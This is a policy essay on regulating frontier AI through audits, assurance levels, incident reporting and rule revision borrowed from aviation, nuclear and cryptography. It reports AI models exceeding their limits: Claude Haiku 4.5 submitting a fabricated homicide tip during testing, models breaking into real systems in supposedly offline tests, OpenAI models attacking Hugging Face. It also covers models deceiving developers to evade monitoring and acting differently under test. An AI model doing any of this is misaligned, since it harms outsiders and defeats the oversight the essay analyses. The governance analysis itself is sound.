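Statutory power matters most when a firm stops cooperating. A public body that tests AI models by agreement can lose access after an unwelcome result. Davies and Smakman therefore wanted a legal basis for the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up without one. They drew their conclusions from case studies, interviews and workshops, which support these safeguards but do not measure how much each one helps.

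### When the firm pays the auditor

Outside auditors may still depend on the firm for income. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories polluted less.

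The results show that an auditor can be formally independent and still tell a client what it wants to hear. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

Having no outside check is even worse. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department at first relied mainly on health-care organisations to assess how well they protected electronic records. When it began auditing a sample, it found many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. It now requires many of them to undergo an independent assessment to stay eligible for contracts.

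### RAND's four options for AI developers

Mitch and colleagues used their comparison of US security regimes to design four options for protecting frontier AI from theft, misuse and sabotage.

| Option | Who checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | Government inspectors and hackers, with protected whistleblowers | High | High | High |
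| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Third-party assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Third-party auditors, with review by an industry committee | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, formally | Low | Low | Low |

In the table, the two most secure options also put the heaviest burden on industry. Mitch and colleagues give the other two the same low burden rating, but expect certification to provide slightly more security than the other. Industry bodies may know better which measures work in practice, but the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards left out some recognised good practice.

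The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on seven regimes and 17 interviews, relatively few of them with current employees of AI developers. The researchers argue that a government that expects catastrophic harm from AI has reason to choose the compulsory regime, and that a more moderate view of the danger may justify a lighter one. The lighter options look inadequate against foreign intelligence services, because a thief can target a developer that did not join.

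### Suspending the right to operate

An inspector's findings carry more weight if the regulator can stop the firm from operating. RAND's compulsory option would let the government suspend a developer's operations. Under the other two formal schemes, the developer would lose its federal authorisation or its certificate.

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used their power to halt operations. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A complete stop also hurts customers and workers, so a regulator may hesitate to order one, and the threat is less of a deterrent to a firm that expects this hesitation.

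Partial suspensions are easier to use. The FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue certificates and capped its production without closing the factory. If an airliner sells for $50 million, the difference between building 38 and 47 a month is $450 million in monthly sales. The cap cost Boeing less than that, because for much of that time it could not have built 47 anyway. The cap also gave Boeing a reason to improve, since the FAA would raise it only when satisfied with production quality.

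A regulator of AI could similarly bar a developer from releasing its next model, or from offering a model to new customers. The EU can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Such an order works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights are already public. An order that covers only sales would also leave the developer free to use the model internally.

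### Public or private auditors for AI

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues made an early attempt to decide which AI checks governments should do themselves. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk US industries, looking separately at who designed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies did more of this work where the possible harm was great or uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the government only judged the auditors.

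Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could examine a company's management and security or test a model from outside. The researchers estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, far more than the 36 the EU had when it began enforcement.

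They did not measure which regimes worked best, so the pattern describes what governments do, not necessarily what they should do. The categories can also mislead. In aviation, the FAA was formally involved at every stage of the 737 MAX's certification, but much of the evidence came from Boeing employees who did not pass on what they knew.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) favors a mostly private system, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a US oversight board can bar accountants from auditing listed companies.

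Frontier AI has very few developers, which makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one of them leaves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs with firms they have audited. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. A levy on developers could fund the audits, with auditors assigned to developers as they were in Gujarat.

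### Audits that allow for deception

The same proposal grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Audits at its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in length, access and cost.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with limited internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
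| AAL-2 | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitors all major activities for years, with full access | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, using several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests for tampered hardware | The company may be trying to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

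In the MCAS case, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted Boeing's description of the software. An AAL-2 auditor who repeated the simulator tests might have found that pilots reacted too slowly, but only if MCAS was in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor would have had access to the internal messages and seen the 2016 redesign as it happened. AAL-4 is meant for a company that would also falsify those records, and AAL-4 auditors attack the monitoring equipment to see whether it can be fooled.

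Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. Both levels mainly catch mistakes and carelessness. In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible with current technology, and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Even the highest level would cost little compared with training a frontier model, so the main obstacles are a lack of technical methods and access. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though that work is also how they know what current assessments miss.

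Until the higher levels are possible, regulators and auditors can make deception riskier. Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden system that no auditor thought to ask about. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditing standards already provide. Neither measure requires new technology, though whistleblowers may need legal protection before they come forward.

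### Audits done by the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues found that full audits of the kind they propose did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few had more access, generally under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested and what they published.

They count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluation group, among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage its work, and METR examined the argument with access to some unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly.

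OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, as the rival teams in the AES contest did. But two companies that test each other can both gain by being lenient, and neither has a duty to the public.

Government institutes in the UK and the US tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. The results are useful, but they come from developers that agreed to take part. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

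The law has begun to encourage outside assessment without always requiring it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third parties helped assess a new frontier model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

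## Reporting incidents and revising rules

Auditors visit a firm occasionally, but the firm is usually the first to know when something goes wrong. A regulator therefore needs firms and their staff to report problems, and needs a way to use the reports to improve the rules. Aviation has done this longer and more successfully than most industries, though mainly for accidents and honest mistakes.

### How aviation learns

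The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates air accidents. Its investigators go to the site, read the flight and maintenance records and interview staff. The board cannot write rules, so it makes recommendations and the FAA decides whether to adopt them. This separation matters because the FAA's own decisions may have contributed to an accident, as they did with the 737 MAX. US law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

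Accidents are too rare to reveal every danger. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks before and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a US pilots' association, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that found people in aviation were not sharing what they knew.

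The FAA began collecting voluntary reports in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, sends urgent hazards to the FAA and publishes its findings. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone.

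The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

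### When the reporter gains from silence

The system assumes that the reporter wants the danger fixed. A pilot who misread a confusing chart, for example, may have to use it again next week. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver, so the system does not depend on their goodwill. But even a pilot who cares only about her licence gains nothing if the chart stays confusing. Correcting the chart also fixes the problem permanently.

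Adversaries try to hide their attacks. They also read published reports, from which they can learn which methods worked and what the defenders noticed. When defenders close one route, adversaries look for another, so past incidents become a poorer guide to future ones. The firm under attack may also want to hide it, for fear that a report could show customers and courts that its security was poor. A waiver of penalties from one regulator does not remove that fear.

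Aviation authorities handle deliberate acts separately from accidents. NASA does not promise confidentiality for reports of crimes such as hijackings and bomb threats, and forwards them with the names attached. If the US Attorney General concludes that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must let the FBI lead the investigation. The FBI may need to keep evidence secret for a trial, while safety investigators want every airline to learn of a danger quickly.

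Confidential reporting can still help against an adversary when the person reporting is a victim. A pilot whose satellite navigation is jammed wants the jamming to stop and has nothing to hide. Confidential reporting works badly when the person who could report was deliberately at fault, or would gain more from staying silent than from the immunity offered for reporting.

### Cyberattacks on aircraft

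The FAA's ordinary rule for aircraft systems requires that any failure that would cause a crash be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but there is no comparable rate for attacks by hackers. For years the FAA dealt with this by writing special conditions for each new aircraft model with connected networks. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule that would require manufacturers of airliners, engines and propellers to assess and reduce the risk from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". They would do this security analysis in addition to the ordinary one.

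The EU has gone further with Part-IS, rules that its aviation safety agency, EASA, helped to write and that took full effect in February 2026. Part-IS requires organisations such as airlines, airports and maintenance companies to look for information-security risks that could endanger flights, prepare to detect and respond to attacks, and report serious incidents and vulnerabilities to their authority within 72 hours of learning of them.

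The security process needs its own specialists, because they ask who could reach a system and what that person would try next. It also needs a close link to ordinary safety work, because the evidence of an attack may come from routine maintenance reports. A mechanic who finds one false sensor reading will probably replace the sensor. Only someone who sees the same reading from six aircraft in one week is likely to suspect an attack. Part-IS therefore requires its reporting system to comply with the EU's general rules on reporting aviation safety events.

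### Ortega's three phases

Ortega, who counts aviation among the security-critical sectors, used the older sectors' practices to design an incident scheme for frontier AI. In the first phase, before releasing a model to the public, a developer writes a "national security case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a programmer without security training find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case.

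The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer has 24 hours to notify a government agency, which coordinates any emergency response. Ortega bases the deadline on existing reporting duties. US laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear plants have 1 to 24 hours, depending on the event's severity. In the third phase, the agency investigates the cause, with access to documents and the model. It can require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

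He illustrates the scheme with an imaginary attack on the electricity grid. A developer finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees, and notifies the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid's operator. Twenty days later it starts to investigate, and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the filter that should have blocked the requests. The agency then requires all developers to test their filters against similar tricks before releasing a model.

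The definition of an incident is the best part of Ortega's proposal. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines a serious AI hazard partly as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms, which an engineer on call at night may be unable to judge. Ortega defines an incident as an event that weakens a claim in the developer's case, so the developer has done much of that thinking in advance. But this definition also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how much an event must weaken a claim before it counts.

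The scheme also differs from aviation regulation in letting one agency both investigate incidents and require changes. That is faster, but the agency may have to investigate an incident that its own earlier decision made possible. A separate investigator with no power to write rules, like the NTSB, would have less reason to protect that decision.

### Incident duties in California and the EU

SB 53 contains a narrower duty. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

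- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

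A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain types will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth kind of incident is reportable before any harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until it led to a death, an injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

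The EU's code of practice handles theft better. Developers that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

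| | Ortega's proposal | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Serious harm, disruption of infrastructure or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline after discovery | 24 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
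| Power to require fixes | Yes, from all relevant developers | None in the reporting duty | Yes, under the AI Act |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's reporting section, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts them from public records requests and has the office publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators may also receive copies with what companies call trade secrets redacted. Some secrecy is sensible when attackers can read the reports. But NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among roughly 100,000 reports a year, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous report describes. The office may therefore publish too little for other developers to learn from. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says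 it is also unclear what consequences any of the reports will have.

### The Philadelphia tip

A case from July 2026 shows how these schemes would deal with a small but awkward incident. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in its tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

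Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. Citing TechCrunch, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says that the company discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own account gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

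On those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to report it. A strict 24-hour deadline would have shortened that 81-day delay by eight days, and California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened it at all.

None of the three schemes would clearly have required a report anyway. The tip injured nobody and disrupted nothing, so it falls outside SB 53 and the EU code. Ortega's scheme covers only incidents caused by publicly deployed systems, and this was an internal test. It is also hard to name a claim about national security that a false tip would weaken. Ortega explicitly leaves out how developers should discover incidents, which was the main problem here. Under the EU code, developers should check sources such as police and media reports, but the police did not know about the tip either.

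A regulator should not want an urgent report of every odd form that a model submits, because it would be overwhelmed, as it is with banks' suspicion reports. It is more worrying that a model acted on a real government website and its developer did not notice for ten weeks. Nuclear plants have to report that kind of failure. Ortega cites a Connecticut plant that notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 because a backup containment system had been inoperable for eight hours, although the reactor was in no danger. AI developers could have a similar duty to report any failure of monitoring or containment that lasts longer than a set time, whether or not it does any harm.

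Incidents are difficult to discover even for a company that is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while it was collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

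Anthropic looked for these incidents and published them voluntarily. A developer that wanted to hide one could search less carefully, because all three deadlines start only when an incident is discovered. A better rule would also set a minimum standard for monitoring. Its deadline would start when a competent developer should have noticed the incident, which is already how the FAA's 10-day limit for pilots works.

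The company's response is easier to defend than its speed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny adds that the company's new monitoring tools blocked all the known cases in its tests. That is weak evidence that the tools would block unknown cases, because the engineers knew what they were trying to catch. Cutting off web access protects outsiders even from behaviour nobody has anticipated.

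### Retiring a standard before it breaks

Regulators use incident reports to change rules after something has gone wrong. Cryptographers also plan to withdraw a standard while it still works, because an adversary who breaks a cipher may secretly read messages without revealing the break.

NIST publishes dates after which US agencies must stop using an algorithm or a key length. It told them to stop making digital signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys by the end of 2013, when the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 768 bits long. In a 2024 draft, it proposed to discourage 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and to ban RSA keys of every length after 2035, because a large enough quantum computer could break them all.

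The dates have to allow for users who are slow to switch and for messages that must stay secret for years. If a message must stay secret for $s$ years and moving everyone to a new system takes $m$ years, the move has to start at least $m+s$ years before the old system breaks, since an adversary can record messages now and decrypt them later. If messages must stay secret for 10 years, the move takes eight years and a quantum computer breaks the old system in 2040, the move had to start by 2022.

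Published factoring results give some idea of the margin that RSA has left. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number. The work needed to factor a number $N$ with the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

$$e^{1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}.$$

By this estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, which a wealthy state could plausibly manage by using more computers. An agency that followed NIST's schedule had stopped signing with 1,024-bit keys six years before the 829-bit result. A 2,048-bit number takes more than 200 billion times as much work as an 829-bit one, so faster software alone is unlikely to threaten it soon. The danger to longer keys comes from a quantum computer or a new mathematical method, and factoring records give little warning of either.

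Regular reviews do not ensure that an outdated standard is retired. The US government adopted the cipher DES in 1977 and was supposed to review it every five years. It renewed the standard in 1993, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours. A fixed end date puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the old standard, but it works only if a replacement is ready. The security programme for US chemical plants had an end date, and nothing replaced it when Congress let it expire in 2023.

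A compute threshold for AI could also have an end date, with a duty to set a new threshold based on the latest evidence. Regulators have no published record of how close the threshold is to failing, as they do for a cipher, so they would have to test models below the threshold.

### Quick changes and fading memory

Revising a rule quickly helps most when an adversary is already exploiting a gap and the fix is narrow. The FAA issued its rule on reinforced cockpit doors four months after the hijackings of 2001. Even then, a regulator that rushes to stop one kind of attack may overlook another. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used a reinforced door to lock the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane.

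Public pressure can also produce a rule that does not fit the cause of an incident. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in 2009, Congress told the FAA to tighten the requirements for co-pilots, and the FAA raised the minimum flying time to 1,500 hours in most cases. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. Investigators blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning, which better training would have addressed more directly.

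Years without an attack create the opposite pressure, to remove rules, because a rule's burdens remain visible while its benefits do not. But those years are weak evidence that the danger has passed. Suppose the chance of an attack is either still 5 percent a year or has fallen to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack is 60 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after ten such years, give the lower figure only a 60 percent chance of being right. The rule itself may also be the reason there were no attacks.

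Some old rules should be removed. In July 2025, the US government stopped making most airline passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints, more than 23 years after a man tried to light a bomb in his. It argued that newer screening technology had made the step unnecessary. This is a good kind of reason to drop a rule, because testers can check whether the new defence works. The case for loosening nuclear security in 2026 rests partly on similar changes in reactor design, but also on savings, which have no bearing on what an attacker can do.

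A regulator can use different procedures for tightening and relaxing rules. It can impose an emergency measure quickly if the measure lapses after a year or so unless the regulator publicly justifies it again. To relax a rule, it can first run a trial at a few sites, compare the results of attack tests from before and after the change, and return to the old rule if the results get worse. The FAA did something similar when it alternated weeks with Boeing in certifying the company's aircraft before letting Boeing do so alone again. Such trials delay savings for firms that deserve them, and they are impossible for changes that cannot be undone, such as allowing a model's weights to be published.

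## Which methods carry over to AI

Suppose anyone could copy a block of plutonium and send it by email. A thief who copied it would leave the original on the shelf, so the plant's accounts would balance and the inspectors' seals would be intact. Radiation detectors at the border would find nothing. The goal of detecting a missing 8 kg within a month would be pointless because nothing would be missing. Police who caught the thief could not get the material back. Supplier controls on reprocessing plants would help only until the first leak, because nobody would need a plant after that.

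Other safeguards would still work. Guards, vetting and two-person rules would still make the first copy harder to take, and they would matter more than they do now because a single failure would be permanent. Attack tests would still show whether intruders could get past the guards. A bomb-maker would still need explosives, electronics and people who could put them together, and governments could watch for those.

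The weights of an AI model are a lot like the plutonium in a nuclear bomb, except that they can be sent over the internet. The chips that run them are a little like the other parts of the bomb.

### The argument from analogy

People who want to borrow a method from another industry usually argue like this:

1. The method works in that industry because the industry has certain features.
2. AI has those features too.
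3. So the method will work for AI.

The first premise can be hard to establish. For example, few countries have built nuclear weapons, but supplier controls are only one of several reasons. The second premise deserves more testing than it usually gets, because people tend to support it with general similarities, such as both technologies being dangerous and dual-use. Those similarities matter only if the method depends on them. Material accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once, and it would work equally well for a harmless material.

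A better way to judge whether a method carries over to AI is to identify the feature it depends on and check whether AI has it. If AI lacks that feature, the method may still work, because regulators or developers can sometimes build a substitute.

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to choose precedents systematically by scoring US agencies on five measures, including how many restrictions their rules contain, how many of their staff have doctorates and how heavily they fine large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first by a wide margin, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA were also in the top 5 percent. This approach helps researchers look beyond the familiar cases. But the measures describe agencies rather than technologies, and they don't cover whether anyone can copy the regulated technology or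 how hard people try to defeat the rules.

### Copying, open release and imitation

Copying a frontier model takes longer than sending an email, which gives defenders some room. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits. Over a line that carries a gigabit per second, a thief would need

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{9}}=8{,}000\text{ seconds},$$

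or a little over two hours. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the secure network to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and somebody may notice it. The limit does not help against an insider who walks out with a disk.

Current defences are probably too weak to stop the most capable thieves. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which is enough to stop criminals but not states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same assessments placed both below level 3. The scale comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to Irregular's *Securing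 AI Model Weights*. Thieves can also take the research ideas behind a model, which are harder to protect because they are spread across many people and documents. RAND has extended its scale to cover these ideas and considers the problem difficult but "not intractable".

A developer can also publish a model's weights. This helps researchers and small companies, but the developer cannot then recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models limit how long restrictions on the leading closed models can keep a capability scarce. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching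 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to questions they can see. The gap is still less than a year on all of these estimates.

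A company can imitate a rival's model even if the weights haven't been stolen or released, by asking the model large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. In a September 2026 advisory, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024. The agencies report that one of the companies, Moonshot AI, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot released K3 as an open-weight model (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of K3's ability came from imitation and how much from Moonshot's own research.

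Securing a model's weights does not stop customers from using its outputs to build an imitation. Nuclear regulators have never had this problem, because buying electricity from a reactor does not teach the buyer how to make plutonium. AI developers therefore have to prevent imitation by controlling access to their models. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual patterns of use and share what they find with one another, because the companies imitating the models spread their requests over many providers.

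### Many uses and constant change

An enrichment plant does one thing, and inspectors can say which uses of its product are forbidden, whereas an AI model can be used for many tasks, and the same request can be innocent or harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a scammer who asks a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email. A marketing company could make the same requests, and only the scammer's plan, which is not available to the model, would distinguish them.

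They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. This is persuasive for crimes made up of ordinary steps, but less so for requests that few honest people make. They also underrate the developer, which can see an account's whole history even when the model is given only one message. A bank similarly judges a payment by the customer's past behaviour. Once the weights are public, nobody can see users' histories in this way.

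Regulators could deal with AI's generality by regulating particular abilities. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier proposes supervised access to biological design tools and compulsory security tests for autonomous systems, and would leave what he calls "boring AI" to existing law. But the dangerous abilities also have good uses. He would supervise systems that can predict how proteins fold, which would include tools that many drug researchers use every day.

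Methods can also fail to carry over because AI changes quickly. US nuclear plants and large EU banks undergo attack tests every three years, which makes sense if the defences and what they protect change slowly. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in 10 months. A dangerous ability could improve as quickly, and the results of a three-year-old test would then apply to a model that hardly anyone still used.

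### Who decides how much danger is too much

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan finds that the regulator usually decides how much risk is acceptable in the older industries of nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. Companies then have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. She finds that AI developers mostly govern themselves, and that the conditions that should trigger a safety measure are loosely defined.

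Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could set a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk. AI forecasters cannot estimate this risk from past cases, as an insurer does with millions of earlier car crashes, or calculate it from the rules of a game, as a poker player does. Their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

That is a good objection to a rule such as "less than one catastrophe in 10,000 years", but it is weaker against security rules, which rarely depend on such a probability. AI regulators can write a design basis threat for the theft of weights without estimating how likely an attack is. For misuse, they could measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. If 10 of 100 untrained volunteers find a planted software flaw with a search engine and 35 find it with the model, the model adds 25 percentage points. Somebody still has to decide how many points are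 too many, and no public body has yet done so for AI.

Making such decisions requires expert staff. The US government built the first reactors and bombs itself, so its nuclear regulators could draw on people who had done the work. In AI, private companies lead development. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers are now also recruiting from US intelligence agencies. This should improve the developers' security, but it takes skilled people away from government. Regulators in older industries have not always matched the firms' expertise either, as the FAA showed with the 737 MAX, so a shortage of experts weakens borrowed methods but does not rule them out.

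### A regulated object that adapts

Nuclear accounting assumes that material stays where people put it, and plutonium behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and can act on their own, so a method borrowed from nuclear accounting does not address these behaviors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

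Methods for managing human insiders fit AI better, and a model is in some ways easier to manage than a person. Unlike a bank with a new employee, a developer can make a thousand copies of its model, give each a different opportunity to misbehave and examine its internal activity, although researchers still understand only part of what they find there. The developer can also restore an earlier version if the new one misbehaves.

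### Features that make AI easier to govern

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator can identify every leading developer and send staff to each one. US bank supervisors, by comparison, deal with thousands of banks. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also record every request and withdraw the model within hours, whereas airlines had to park their aircraft and wait when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

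Frontier AI also has a large physical presence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Data centres on that scale need land, power lines and cooling, which makes them hard to hide.

These advantages shrink as a capability gets older, because it spreads from frontier developers, which a regulator can visit, to home computers, which are too numerous to visit. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

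### The methods compared

| Method | Feature it needs | Does AI have it? | What someone would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | Attackers whose abilities change slowly | Partly; AI tools make attacks cheaper | Attacker levels with stated budgets, revised often, and state help against foreign intelligence |
| Numerical threshold | A number that tracks the danger for years | Only briefly | Expiry dates, and tests of models below the threshold |
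| Open design with a secret key | A small secret that the defender can change | Yes for encrypted weights, no for filters | Defences that still work when attackers know the filter |
| Control of an input | A scarce input with no substitute | Partly, for training; much less for running a copied model | Chip location checks, and limits that follow improving methods |
| Material accounting | Theft that leaves a gap | Yes for chips, no for weights | Records of every access to weights, and limits on outgoing data |
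| Attack test | A subject that behaves the same when tested | Yes for guards and networks, not reliably for models | More realistic tests, and monitoring in use |
| Gatekeeper | Dangerous customers who must go through a few firms | Yes for hosted models and large chip orders, no for open weights | Shared warnings between firms, and appeals for refused customers |
| Fine | An offender within reach of a court | Yes for most leading developers, no for foreign states | Better detection of hidden violations |
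| Certification | A stable product and an agreed standard | No | Measures of danger, and new approval after major changes |
| Incident report and recall | An owner who notices failures and can withdraw the product | Partly for hosted models, no for open weights | A minimum standard of monitoring |

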